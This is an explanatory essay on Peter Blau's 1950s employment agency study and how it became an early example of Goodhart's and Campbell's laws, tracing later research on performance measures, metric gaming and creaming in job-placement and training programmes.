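# Peter Blau's employment agency study as an early case of Goodhart's law

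## The agency, the study and the law it came to illustrate

Peter Blau's employment agency study is a sociological account of how officials in an American public employment agency worked when their managers measured their output. The agency existed to find people suitable jobs, but its managers counted interviews, so the interviewers, who matched job seekers to openings, concentrated on holding interviews. Blau published the account in *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955, revised edition 1963). Later writers have treated it as an early case of Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

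The interview count was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a hard-to-measure goal. Whether it was a reasonable one depends on what an employment office did and which parts of that work a manager could count.

### From opening to placement

Public employment offices appeared in New York and San Francisco in the late 1860s, partly to help vagrants who came to the cities in winter. By 1932 twenty-four states ran their own services. In 1964, according to *Job Vacancy Surveys in the United States*, employers notified the public service of about 8.2 million nonfarm openings, and it filled about 6.3 million of them, close to 16 per cent of all new hires in the country. Employers used the service by choice and might stop if an office kept sending them unsuitable people.

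The Russell Sage Foundation's *Statistical Procedure of Employment Offices* gives the fullest description of the daily routine. Bryce Stewart, a former head of Canada's employment service, and Annabel Stewart surveyed seven countries for it in 1930 and 1931. The basic steps were the same when Blau did his study some twenty years later, although record-keeping had changed.

The agency's work began when an employer placed an order, usually by telephone. A clerk wrote on a card the occupation, the skill required, the wage, how long the job would probably last, and the sex, age and race or nationality of the worker the employer wanted. The agency counted each worker requested as one opening, so a single order could contain many openings. When a job seeker applied, an official recorded enough about the person to judge which openings might suit them.

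An interviewer talked to the applicant and looked through the open orders for one that fitted. If there was one, the interviewer made a referral by sending the applicant to the employer, normally with an introduction card that doubled as a return postcard. After meeting the applicant, the employer marked on the card whether the person had the job and posted it back. If no card came back, most offices telephoned or wrote to find out what had happened. A referral that led to a hiring counted as a placement.

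A manager can count interviews without leaving the building. American offices in the Stewarts' time did not usually report them, but offices in and around Paris did, calling them "visits". Referrals are nearly as easy to count. Counting placements requires an answer from someone outside the office, and the Stewarts found that some offices, against instructions, recorded everyone they had referred as placed.

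A suitable match is harder still to measure, because its quality becomes clear over months at the employer's workplace and people can disagree about it. A machinist who takes a labourer's job has work, and may be glad of it, but few would call the match a good one. The office's cards also could not show what job the same person would have found without help.

The placement figure was the closest of these counts to the goal, but it still measured the goal only loosely. Every American state in the survey counted a placement even when the job lasted only a few hours, whereas Switzerland ignored jobs of less than two days. Nearly every state also treated a job that fell vacant again as a new opening, and the next hiring as a new placement. An office could therefore report two placements if it sent the wrong person, who left within the week, and then sent someone else, but only one if it chose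 well the first time. The states kept few records that might have corrected for this. No state tabulated its placements by how long the jobs lasted, beyond separating out casual and day work. Connecticut published only the highest and lowest wages in the positions it filled, and New York had stopped asking its offices for average weekly wages.

Employment office figures could follow the labour market closely and still be a poor guide to the quality of the offices' own work. The Stewarts describe how W. A. Berridge combined the ratio of openings to applicants in six states into a single index and compared it with the number of people on factory payrolls. From 1919 to 1922 the two series had a correlation of 0.96, after he removed the seasonal swings. Yet Berridge thought the same statistics were of little if any use for comparing how effectively different states placed people. A manager who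 wanted to know which interviewers were good at their jobs faced the same difficulty in judging performance from the figures.

### Blau's study and the question behind it

Blau, a refugee from Vienna and a US Army veteran, entered the sociology department at Columbia University in 1946. His 1952 doctoral thesis, on personal relations in two government agencies, including the employment agency, became his 1955 book. In 1954 he published an article, *Co-operation and Competition in a Bureaucracy*, in the *American Journal of Sociology*.

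Blau's supervisor was Robert Merton, a sociologist who had long been interested in unanticipated consequences. These are effects of a deliberate action that nobody planned and that can defeat the action's purpose. Merton had applied the idea to officials in a 1940 essay, which he reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). He began with the standard sociological account of bureaucracy, Max Weber's, which describes it as precise, reliable and efficient, and then examined the drawbacks of the same arrangements.

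Merton's answer has four steps. An effective bureaucracy needs its officials to behave reliably, so it demands strict devotion to the rules. This devotion turns the rules into absolutes, and officials stop seeing them as means to a purpose. They then adapt badly to cases that the rule-makers did not foresee. As a result, the features that make the organisation efficient in general make it inefficient in particular instances. This is goal displacement, in which people come to pursue a means or rule in place of the end it was meant to serve. In the phrase Merton quotes, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value".

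His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. The law required new citizens to have lived in the United States for five continuous years, presumably to make sure that they had a real attachment to the country. American officials refused Balchen citizenship papers because the Antarctic expedition had taken him out of the country, even though he was serving an American expedition on a ship under the American flag.

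Blau's interviewers fit this pattern only in part. Training, pensions and promotion by seniority all encourage Merton's official to become attached to the rules, and the typical symptom is a refusal to bend. An interviewer whose managers count interviews need not be attached to the number, but is likely to work differently because a supervisor reads it. Merton also expected relatively little competition among officials, since seniority decided who rose. A tally for each person gives colleagues something to compete over, and competition was one of the two subjects in the title of Blau's 1954 article. Blau knew from the idea of goal displacement what sort of outcome to look for, but he had to find the mechanism by watching people work.

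The study has lasted mainly because of how Blau observed the agency. Scott and Calhoun (2004), in *Peter Michael Blau*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, place the thesis in a tradition of research on work groups in industry. But Blau studied white-collar officials, while earlier researchers had mostly studied manual workers. He also followed the Columbia anthropologist Conrad Arensberg in keeping a systematic record of which workers dealt with which others, rather than relying only on informal observation and interviews. Scott and Calhoun were students of Blau's and write as admirers, so their description of his method is more useful than their praise of the book as a classic, which deserves some discount.

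The method suited the problem. A rise in interviews in the agency's monthly figures could mean that interviewers were working harder for job seekers, hurrying people through, or holding interviews with little point. To tell these apart, a researcher has to watch the interviews or at least talk at length to the people in them. Records of who consulted whom add further evidence, because counting each person's output may change how colleagues treat one another as well as the public.

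A close study of one employment agency is a narrow basis for claims about organisations in general. It is much better at showing how a count changes people's work than at showing how often this happens elsewhere.

### Goodhart's footnote and Strathern's sentence

Goodhart's law, which later writers applied to the case, came from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985, and in a memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997), he describes how he came to state the law.

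In 1970 the Bank published research by Goodhart and colleagues on the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms choose to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked quite stable in the British data. If the demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, the Bank could manage the money supply by changing rates, without direct limits on bank lending. The Bank used the research as one argument for lifting those limits, and the authorities lifted them in 1971. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. Broad money, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain.

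Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart thought the reform itself explained much of what had happened. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, and they bid so hard that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money in a bank. Such loans increase the measured quantity of money without anyone spending more. Over the same period, the relationship for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, held up well. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern in other developed countries, where the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

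Goodhart made the observation in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. In the usual wording, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when the authorities use it as a means of control. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an online repost of a first-person account by Goodhart, and Steele's *What is Goodhart's Law?* (1999) both give this version. In Goodhart's memoir, the law concerns a government that relies on a regularity, and the regularity "will collapse", without "tend to". The weaker form is more defensible, since he also says that the remark rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

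Steele points out that the regularities Goodhart's law describes are real, not accidents of the data, but that they depend heavily on the institutions in force when somebody collected the figures. Changing those institutions to exploit a regularity may remove the conditions that produced it. In the reposted account, Goodhart adds that people under a new system of control usually have an incentive to adjust their behaviour to meet the target. The authorities who set the target, he says, also want to report success, and may hold back when they notice someone manipulating the result.

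The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on the spread of audit in British universities. She observed that auditors examined the provision institutions made for students' education more than the education itself. That provision is a proxy in the sense defined above.

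The two sentences make different claims, though people often quote them interchangeably. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities, such as money and income, observed in past data, while Strathern's is about whether a single measure remains a good one. Strathern's requires no earlier statistics and covers every target without exception. That makes it easier to apply and also easier to refute, since one target that remained a good measure would disprove it.

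The employment agency fits Strathern's wording better than Goodhart's. Managers who judge interviewers by their number of interviews are assuming that more interviews bring more good matches. Perhaps that was roughly true before anyone counted interviews. Goodhart's version applies only if it was, because it describes the collapse of an existing regularity. The interviewers' incentives also differed from those of the British banks in 1972, which were competing for business and were not graded on the growth of broad money. The agency counted each interviewer's work, which is much closer to the incentive Goodhart described afterwards than to the events that prompted his footnote.

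Blau could not have used either formulation, because his book appeared twenty years before the conference in Australia and forty-two years before Strathern's paper. The terms available to him were Merton's. Other people, including the psychologist Donald Campbell, later connected the study with a general law about measurement. Campbell cited it in support of a law of his own.

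## What counting did to the interviewers' work

### The count of interviews

When managers count interviews, an interviewer gets the same credit for each one, whatever its result. Most of the useful work, such as searching the open job orders and telephoning employers, happens late in the interview or after it. This work doesn't add to the count, and it takes time the interviewer could use to see the next applicant.

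If a thorough interview takes thirty minutes and a hasty one takes ten, an interviewer can complete twelve thorough interviews or thirty-six hasty ones in a six-hour day. A count of interviews would make the hasty interviewer look three times as productive, even if nobody they saw found work.

V. F. Ridgway described this effect on interviewers in a 1956 article on the harmful side effects of performance measurement. According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, public employment interviewers rushed their interviews because managers judged them by the number they held, and they placed very few applicants. The summary gives no placement rate and no earlier figure for comparison, so the size of the loss is unknown. It is easier to believe that placements fell, because interviewers could not raise their counts by slowing down.

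Counting interviews can distort the work even when no one is lazy. Austin (1996), in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, uses Blau's agency to distinguish how much effort people put in from how they divide it among their tasks. Interviewers can work very hard and achieve nothing if no one contacts employers. A supervisor who watches the interview count rise is therefore seeing real work, but needs another figure to learn that much of it is misdirected.

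### Referrals, placements and ratios

In response, the agency's managers began to track referrals and placements as well as interviews, along with the ratios between them. Blau (1957), in *Formal Organization*, was fairly hopeful about such records. He compared them with the assembly line, which also controls people's work without anyone giving orders. He thought records were more adaptable because they suit clerical and even professional jobs and can cover quality as well as quantity, since an office can count many kinds of error and success.

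Each added figure closes a gap left by an earlier one, but an interviewer can still improve it without making better matches. The possibilities in the last column below are inferred from how each figure works, not taken from Blau's observations.

| Indicator | Fault it can correct | How an interviewer could still improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews held | Seeing too few clients | Keep interviews short |
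| Referrals made | Interviews that end with no attempt to find a job | Send people to jobs they are unlikely to get |
| Placements made | Referrals that employers turn down | Fill the easiest openings, or keep openings from colleagues |
| Referrals per interview | Interviews held only to raise the total | Refer doubtful applicants |
| Placements per referral | Careless referrals | Refer only near-certain hires |

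The two ratios are more useful together than apart. In a hypothetical month, an interviewer holds 100 interviews, makes 40 referrals and achieves 20 placements, which gives 0.40 referrals per interview and 0.50 placements per referral. If the interviewer sends another 20 people to jobs they have no chance of getting, the first ratio rises to 0.60 and the second falls to 0.33. Multiplying the ratios gives placements per interview, which stays at 0.20. A supervisor who reads both figures can see that the extra referrals achieved nothing. But an interviewer can still improve both ratios by giving time only to the applicants who are easiest to place.

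Blau reports that the performance records led interviewers to concentrate on making many placements. This was a clear improvement on concentrating on the number of interviews, because an interviewer could not produce a placement simply by interviewing faster. But none of the five indicators measured whether the job suited the person or lasted beyond the first week. They also left out the help interviewers gave each other, because a placement went on the record of whoever made the match.

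### Competition for openings

Blau says the records were public within the agency, so every interviewer knew how their work compared with everyone else's. He thought this was much of the reason the records worked. Someone who can see where they stand will try to improve without a supervisor stepping in, and will also notice when a colleague moves ahead.

The interviewers competed for openings. Suppose an employer phones on Monday to ask for a machinist, and the interviewer who takes the call has none waiting, but a colleague is talking to one. If the first interviewer passes the order on, the employer gets a machinist at once and the colleague gets credit for the placement. If the first interviewer holds the order until Thursday, when a less experienced machinist comes in, the first interviewer gets the credit. The agency reports one placement either way, but in the second case the employer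 has waited three days for a weaker worker, and the better machinist has gone home without a job. If nobody suitable had come in by Thursday, the employer might have hired elsewhere, and the agency would have lost the placement.

Blau compared a more competitive group of interviewers with a less competitive one. Competitive interviewers produced more than others, but the more competitive group produced less. He reports this result without figures in a footnote to the 1957 article, as an example of a group's make-up changing how its members behave or perform, beyond the effect of each member's own characteristics. Blau calls this a structural effect.

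Blau's main example of an effect that runs in opposite directions for individuals and groups comes from Samuel Stouffer's wartime research on American soldiers. Soldiers who had been promoted took a more favourable view of the chances of promotion than those who had not. But among soldiers of the same rank, those in units with many promotions took a less favourable view than those in units with few. A promotion raises one person's standing and lowers everyone else's by comparison. Similarly, an interviewer's competitiveness at the agency helped that interviewer and held back the rest.

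Blau states the principle in words, and simple algebra shows when it holds. Suppose an interviewer's output rises by *b* for each point of their own competitiveness and falls by *c* for each point of their colleagues' average competitiveness. If the whole group becomes one point more competitive, average output changes by *b* − *c*. When *c* is larger than *b*, more competitive groups produce less than other groups, even though the more competitive interviewers within each group produce more than their colleagues.

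If keeping openings back only moved placements from one desk to another, gains would equal losses (*b* = *c*) and the group's total would stay the same. Blau's result therefore implies that competition prevented some placements. Openings may have gone stale while interviewers held them back, or interviewers may have spent time guarding openings instead of filling them. The bad match on Thursday does not show up in this comparison, because it still counts as a placement. If productivity means placements, the measured loss is probably smaller than the real one.

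The comparison is a weak test of the cause, though. Blau illustrates a proper test with an invented study of fifty work groups, each of about ten people, which asks whether discussing problems with colleagues improves performance. He separates people who often discuss their problems from those who rarely do, then checks whether people in each category do better in groups where discussion is common. In his example, frequent discussers score 0.85 in those groups and 0.65 in the others, while people who rarely discuss their problems score 0.70 and 0.40. Since the individuals compared are equally talkative, the difference must come from something about the group.

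Other differences between groups might even out across fifty groups, but this comparison had only one competitive group and one co-operative group, and nobody had assigned the interviewers to them at random. The groups may have dealt with different trades or employers. A shortage of openings would be especially awkward, because it could make interviewers compete harder and also reduce their placements, even if competition itself did no harm. Blau raises another difficulty about group norms that also applies here. The method needs some people who behave differently from the rest of their group. If nearly everyone in one group competes and hardly anyone in the other does, there are too few similar individuals to compare.

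Blau was right to compare groups as well as individuals. Comparing individuals alone would have shown only that competitive interviewers produced more, and a manager might have concluded that the office needed more of them.

### Productivity, supervisors and clients

Blau's view of the records was largely favourable, despite the trouble over openings. In the 1957 article he says that introducing them in the employment agency raised productivity, improved relations between interviewers and their supervisors, and promoted a detached and impartial attitude towards clients. He then adds that they also encouraged competition that interfered with the work.

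Of these benefits, the rise in productivity is the hardest to assess. Placements depend on how many openings employers offer, which changes with the labour market. Without a similar office still working under the old system, a comparison of one agency before and after a change cannot easily separate the effect of the records from the effect of a year with more openings. Austin also distinguishes measurement meant to motivate people from measurement meant to inform, and argues that figures meant to inform are most trustworthy when people behave as though nobody were measuring them. The agency's figures were meant to motivate, so any measure of productivity based on placements uses a number that interviewers had good reason to push up.

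The gain was still real, because the people placed got jobs whatever the interviewer's motive. If interviewers filled more of the openings available to them, both job seekers and employers benefited. But a higher placement figure does not show how much of the increase came from good matches.

The evidence on supervisors is better, since it does not depend on placements. Blau starts from what he calls the flow of demand, meaning who makes requests of whom. In most organisations demands flow downwards, with supervisors giving instructions and checking the results. He cites research showing that this kind of close supervision lowers productivity. He suggests that the flow can reverse on a car assembly line. The conveyor sets the pace, so the foreman no longer has to press people to work faster and can spend the time on their difficulties. Workers then go to the foreman for help more often than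 the foreman goes to them with orders.

Statistical records had a similar effect in both government agencies Blau studied. Supervisors with exact figures did not need to keep checking on workers and could wait for them to ask for advice. The figures also made conversations about poor work less awkward. A supervisor's low opinion of someone's work is easy to resent, but when both are looking at the same poor record, the supervisor can offer to help improve it.

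Blau's tally of who dealt with whom supported this. The more a supervisor relied on the records to evaluate subordinates, the larger the share of their contacts that the subordinates began. This is only a correlation, and the causation may run the other way. A supervisor whose staff already came forward with their problems could rely on the figures to check their work, while one who did not trust the staff might want to watch them in person. A larger share of contacts begun by subordinates also need not mean better relations, though people seldom seek advice from a supervisor they fear.

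The records also gave officials more discretion, because a supervisor who could judge results had less need to dictate methods. This is perhaps the least expected of Blau's findings, since counting people's output did, in one sense, tighten control over them. Interviewers had to answer for a number at the end of the month, but in between they were freer than they would have been under close supervision. Blau cites studies of other workplaces in which people with more say over their work were more satisfied and less often absent.

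Blau found that impersonal records led to impersonal treatment of clients through several steps, rather than simply by making interviewers cold, and he uses this to warn against guessing at causes. Because interviewers wanted placements, they stopped paying attention to anything about a client that had no bearing on getting one, including whether they liked the person. Some clients objected to this treatment, and the arguments that followed made it hard to stay detached. An interviewer might lose their temper, or change a decision to keep the peace. Interviewers relieved the strain by complaining and joking about clients among themselves. The next quarrel then bothered them less, and they could go on treating people impartially even when it risked another one.

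How fair this was depends on whose preferences are involved. The records gave interviewers a reason to set aside their own likes and dislikes, but not an employer's. If an employer would hire only white workers, sending anyone else would not produce a placement, so an interviewer who cared only about placements would have complied. Blau's claim covers irrelevant personal considerations, and a prejudice that decides who gets hired is relevant to the placement count.

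The benefit to clients also depended on goodwill among interviewers, which competition could damage. Joking with colleagues about a difficult client and passing on an opening both require it. The same records that made interviewers need one another's support also gave them a reason to withhold information from one another. It would be useful to know whether the more competitive group was also worse at staying calm with clients, but Blau does not connect the two findings in his article.

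### How the staff adapted

Blau writes that the staff responded to the new operating problems by developing new practices and new ways of dealing with one another, so the competition did not simply keep getting worse. He thought organisations usually change this way. A solution to one problem has side effects, people adjust to them, and their adjustments may create new problems.

Blau attributed this to conflicts between an organisation's needs, not to careless management. The means of meeting one need, he argued, often work against another. One example was Merton's point that pressure to follow the rules makes officials worse at handling unusual cases. Similarly, judging people by their results encourages them to take responsibility for complicated work, but also causes anxiety that interferes with their decisions. On this view, even if a manager found a perfect set of indicators for today's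 faults, new faults would appear later.

The argument also has a more hopeful side, because people facing a recurring problem have experience with it. Blau's example is a work group that has stood together against excessive demands from its superiors and so finds the next overbearing foreman less threatening. Interviewers who had seen what hoarding did to their office might likewise have dealt with it faster the second time. Or they might have become better at hoarding, since people also learn from experience how to exploit a system.

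The agency can illustrate this theory, but Blau recognised that one organisation cannot establish it. He recommended comparing departments within a large organisation, which can support more limited conclusions. His comparison of the two groups of interviewers did this on a small scale. To study change, he proposed adapting the panel method, in which researchers return to the same people at intervals. At the employment agency, that would have meant returning after the new practices had settled in to see whether the interviewers were still sharing their job openings.

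## How the case became evidence for a general law, from 1956 onward

### Ridgway's single, multiple and composite measures

Ridgway's article came out a year after Blau's book and listed the interview count with other measures that had gone wrong in factories and government offices. According to Martin's summary, Ridgway thought quantitative measures were useful but that managers trusted them too much because they knew little about how measurement changes behaviour.

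Another of Martin's examples concerns investigators in a law enforcement agency who had a quota of eight cases a month. Towards the end of the month they picked quick, easy cases to reach eight and left harder ones waiting, even when those were more urgent. Martin gives no source for the example, but it may well be Blau's too, because the second agency in Blau's book was a federal one whose agents investigated whether firms obeyed the law. If so, two of the five single-measure examples that Martin lists rest on one researcher's observations.

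The obvious remedy for a bad single measure is to use several. The management writer Peter Drucker had recommended eight areas of measurement in 1954, including innovation, profitability and public responsibility. Ridgway objected that people with several figures to improve must judge for themselves whether a gain in one is worth a loss in another.

With a composite measure, the manager makes that judgement for them by fixing a weight for each figure and adding up the results. Ridgway described an Air Force composite that lowered morale, set crews against one another and distorted communication, which sounds much like the competition for openings in Blau's agency. The weights can also be wrong. Suppose an employment office gave one point for an interview and five for a placement. An interviewer who could hold six short interviews in the time it takes to make one placement would score more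 by interviewing.

Martin's summary mentions the employment agency only under single measures. It leaves out that the agency had changed its records and that Blau thought the change had mostly worked.

### Campbell's law and the origin of the creaming story

Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, drew a general law from cases of this kind. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to falsify it, and the more it will tend to damage the activity it was supposed to track. He had presented a version of the paper at a conference in Hungary in 1974, and a journal reprinted the paper in 1979.

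Campbell counted these as two laws, and his police example shows the difference. Some police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the crime, which corrupted the indicator. They could also raise it by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which corrupted justice itself. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that some burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed.

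Two pages after stating the law, Campbell writes that judging the staff of Blau's employment agency by the number of cases they handled led to quick, ineffective interviews and placements. This supports the second law much better than the first. The interviewers did hold the interviews they reported, so the count of interviews was accurate, but the work suffered.

In the next sentence, Campbell says that rating staff by the number of people they placed led them to concentrate on the easiest cases and neglect those who most needed the service, a practice known as creaming. He cites Miller and colleagues (1970) for this, but it is easy to mistake for Blau's finding because it directly follows the summary of Blau. The placement records Blau described could plausibly have led to creaming, but Campbell's paragraph is not evidence that Blau saw it happen.

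Campbell's paragraph also presents both counts as failures and mentions none of the benefits that Blau credited to the placement records. The omission is understandable, since he was collecting examples of harm, but it makes the case look like more straightforward evidence for the law than it is.

Campbell took his evidence seriously but called it "predominantly anecdotal", and most of it would fail the standard he sets elsewhere in the same paper. He argues there that observing events as they naturally occur leaves their causes uncertain, and that experiments are meant to reduce this uncertainty. He harshly criticises a plan to have five anthropologists spend five years studying a single school system, with no observations from before the new programme and no comparison with another system. Blau's comparison of two groups of interviewers was only somewhat better than this design.

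But Campbell also defended close observation. He thought that when a programme's staff and clients contradict its statistics, evaluators should suspect the statistics until they understand why. Laboratory scientists discover a broken meter in much the same way, by noticing that its reading makes no sense given everything else they know. On this view, a study like Blau's is a good way to find out that an indicator has gone wrong. But observing one agency for a limited time can't establish how often indicators go wrong, or that they become more corrupted the more they are used, as Campbell's law claims.

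### Austin's model of partial supervision

Austin, who quotes both Ridgway and Campbell's law, wanted to know when measurement does this kind of damage. His model has a customer who wants a result, a manager who sets the rewards and a worker who divides effort among several tasks, all of which affect the result. Under full supervision the manager measures every task, but under partial supervision the manager measures and rewards only some of them, and the worker shifts effort towards those.

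Blau's agency is Austin's running example. In an invented illustration of the mechanism, an interviewer splits a 40-hour week between *x* hours of interviewing and *y* hours of contacting employers. At two interviews an hour, the interview count is 2*x*. The value of the work to job seekers and employers is √(*xy*), which is zero if either task gets no time.

| Hours interviewing (*x*) | Hours contacting employers (*y*) | Interview count (2*x*) | Value (√(*xy*)) |
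|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 22 | 18 | 44 | 19.9 |
| 36 | 4 | 72 | 12 |
| 40 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

An even split of the interviewer's hours gives the highest value. Moving from 20 and 20 hours to 36 and 4 raises the count by 80 per cent and cuts the value by 40 per cent, though the total hours are the same. Moving the first two hours raises the count by a tenth and barely lowers the value, while moving the last four reduces the remaining value to zero. A mild incentive might therefore do little harm where a strong one does a great deal, which is the pattern Campbell's law describes.

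The result assumes that each task is worth little without the other. If an hour of either task were worth the same no matter how much of the other was done, shifting hours to the counted task would raise the count without any loss. The assumption seems right for an employment office, since it can't fill jobs without both openings and applicants to interview.

The example also applies to Ridgway's composite measures. Suppose the manager counts employer contacts too, which the interviewer can make at two an hour, and adds them to the interview count. Every division of the week now scores 80, so the interviewer cannot use the total to decide how to divide the time. If contacts count even slightly more than interviews, the interviewer scores highest by spending all 40 hours on the telephone and holding no interviews.

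An unmeasured office would not necessarily do better. Austin separates the extra effort that an incentive brings out from the distortion it causes, which work in opposite directions. In the example, the distorted week of 36 and 4 hours has a value of 12. An unmeasured interviewer could produce the same value in 24 well-divided hours, so the count does more good than harm only if the staff would otherwise put in less than 24 hours of real work. Blau's report of higher productivity under the later records is consistent with this, because those records covered more of the work and may also have made people work harder.

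Full supervision would remove the distortion, but measuring every important task is expensive and sometimes impossible. Austin's alternative is delegation, in which managers rely on the staff's own motivation and accept that some people will do less. He thinks managers often choose badly between the two because they mistake partial supervision for full supervision, which is easy to do when the count is rising. Managers also cannot solve the problem by promising to use the figures only for information. They could still use the figures differently later, and Austin points out that staff who know this will prepare to be judged by them.

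### A voluntary agency under placement quotas

In *Social Services in the Iron Cage*, Latimore (1979) describes an agency much like Blau's in which something close to creaming did take place. The Youth Employment Agency, a voluntary organisation in a large eastern American city, found jobs for young people in trouble with the law and prided itself on taking the hardest to place. Until 1973 its government contracts required only its "best effort". From then on they included placement and retention quotas, with a monthly timetable and penalties for missing them. One contract required at least half the people placed to keep their jobs for 30 working days, a stricter test than any placement count in Blau's agency.

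Latimore studied the agency from 1972 to 1976 and sampled its files. In 1970–72, 6 of 36 clients (17 per cent) did not return after their first interview. In 1974–76, 22 of 54 (41 per cent) did not return. The share probably rose, but because the samples are small, the size of the increase is very uncertain (the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 6 to 42 percentage points).

The interviewers, whom Latimore calls counselors, used to keep a list of people available for work, reserve a suitable job when one came up and telephone the client. By 1976 clients had to keep in touch themselves, which the interviewers described as a test of motivation. The youngest did worst on this test, with 64 per cent of clients aged 16 to 18 having only one interview, against 25 per cent of those aged 19 to 21. Clients who dropped out also tended to have less schooling and slightly less work experience.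 One interviewer said they were the clients who needed the agency most.

It is hard to say how much of this the quotas caused. The local job market was also getting worse, with unemployment above 11 per cent for much of 1976. An interviewer with fewer jobs to offer might concentrate on the candidates most likely to be hired, whatever the contract said. Some clients would have given up anyway. Latimore interviewed a handful of new clients before and after their first session, and most were less hopeful afterwards of getting a job they would like. This suggests the interviewers had some influence on the motivation they were testing, but he had only nine usable answers on that question.

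Unlike in Blau's case, nobody counted the individual interviewers' placements. The agency had briefly tried personal quotas but dropped them after the staff resisted. The pressure fell on the organisation, which by 1976 got more than 90 per cent of its money from government contracts, but the staff behaved as though they had quotas of their own. Latimore took from Blau the idea that professional training and job security protect an organisation's goals from its performance standards. These interviewers had little of either. They cared about their clients and said the difficult cases gave them the most satisfaction, but they dropped many of those cases.

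### Job training under performance standards

Much larger studies became possible after 1982, when the Job Training Partnership Act set up a federal programme for disadvantaged people in the United States. More than 600 local centres offered classroom training, subsidised work and help with finding a job. States rewarded centres according to how many trainees had jobs when they left the programme or 13 weeks later, and how much those trainees earned. The reward money could add as much as 20 to 30 per cent to a successful centre's budget, but the centre couldn't pay it to staff as bonuses.

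*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) used an experiment at 16 of these centres. Researchers randomly assigned accepted applicants either to a group that could use the programme or to a control group that had to wait 18 months. They then tracked applicants' earnings for 18 months, and for 30 months in some cases.

The paper defines creaming more exactly. Let *Y*₁ be what a person earns after the programme and *Y*₀ what the same person would have earned without it. The programme is meant to raise *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, but its performance measures reward only *Y*₁. Suppose one applicant would earn $10,000 without training and $11,000 with it, and another $4,000 and $6,000. The measures favour the first, although the second gains twice as much. If the first gained more, creaming would be efficient. If everyone gained the same amount, the total gain would be the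 same whomever a centre picked.

The last possibility was roughly right for much of the earnings range. Nobody can observe the same person with and without training, so Heckman and colleagues assumed that people would keep the same rank in either case and compared, for instance, the middle earner in one group with the middle earner in the other. Among women, the estimated gain was zero for the bottom fifth, who had no earnings in either group, and roughly constant from there up to the 90th percentile. They concluded that creaming caused at most modest gains or losses in efficiency, and that any objection to it had to rest on fairness. In a later book chapter, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith added that creaming might bring a small efficiency gain.

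This finding has important limits. The estimates for particular kinds of applicant, such as women on welfare, varied a good deal, and by the paper's own account the samples were too small to rule out substantial losses. Directing services to the bottom fifth would also probably reduce the programme's total gains substantially, according to the paper, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that focusing on people who are hard to serve would reduce them only slightly. Most importantly, the finding covers only the effect of creaming on total gains, and the people whom a centre turns away still lose their chance of help.

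The evidence that the centres creamed at all is mixed. A study of Tennessee estimated that 61.6 per cent of trainees would have been placed in jobs if eligible people had joined at random, compared with an actual 70.7 per cent. Some of that gap must reflect who chose to apply. At four other centres, accepted applicants were less likely to be enrolled if they were black or poor, or lacked a high school education or recent work, and staff had most influence at that stage. But Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996), in *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, found that caseworkers at a centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, preferred the least employable applicants, and suggested that the standards may have held back a preference the staff already had for the neediest. Latimore's interviewers had a similar preference and gave it up, perhaps because their agency's survival depended on the quotas.

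Barnow and Smith (2004) are more critical in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*. They conclude that performance systems mostly produced creaming and strategic behaviour, and failed to make programmes more useful to participants. Jeffrey Smith is also an author of the 2002 paper, and the two papers' conclusions are compatible because creaming can be common and still have little effect on the total gain.

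A more serious problem for the standards was that the short-run measures barely predicted long-run gains. Heckman and colleagues divided the experiment's participants into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, race and education, and tested whether groups that scored well on the measures also gained most from the programme. In one comparison, an extra dollar of hourly wage at the end of training was associated with $465 more in estimated gains over 18 months, but the standard error was $395 and the wage explained only about 3 per cent of the variation. Many of the other relationships were negative. Even a centre that served its clients without favouritism could therefore have been pursuing a target that did not reflect their long-run gains.

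This failed proxy is not enough to show Goodhart's law or Campbell's, because the measures may have been poor before they became targets. To find out, a researcher needs to know how well a measure tracked the goal before anyone was rewarded for it. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose that if the correlation between a measure and the true goal falls once people are rewarded for the measure, they are gaming it. Their data from a public organisation fit that prediction. Of all the work on job programmes, this comes closest to a direct test of the law. Blau's study could not provide such a test, since he had no record of how well interviews predicted good matches before managers counted them.

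Gaming also does harm beyond making figures misleading. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) studied agents who reported their results strategically to win larger awards, and found that this damaged the organisation's real goal.

The experiment at the 16 centres measured gains properly, but it took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million, as Courty and Marschke (2003) point out in *Making Government Accountable*. No manager can wait that long to find out how a centre is doing. The Department of Labor instead tried to correct the cheap measures by comparing each centre's results with a prediction that allowed for the local economy and the kinds of people it served. Rewards for enrolling particular groups also helped, up to a point. In *Curbing Creamskimming*, Courty, Kim and Marschke found that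 caseworkers enrolled more people from a group when the reward for it rose, and that the extra people were weaker performers. Staff could still choose the most promising people within each group.

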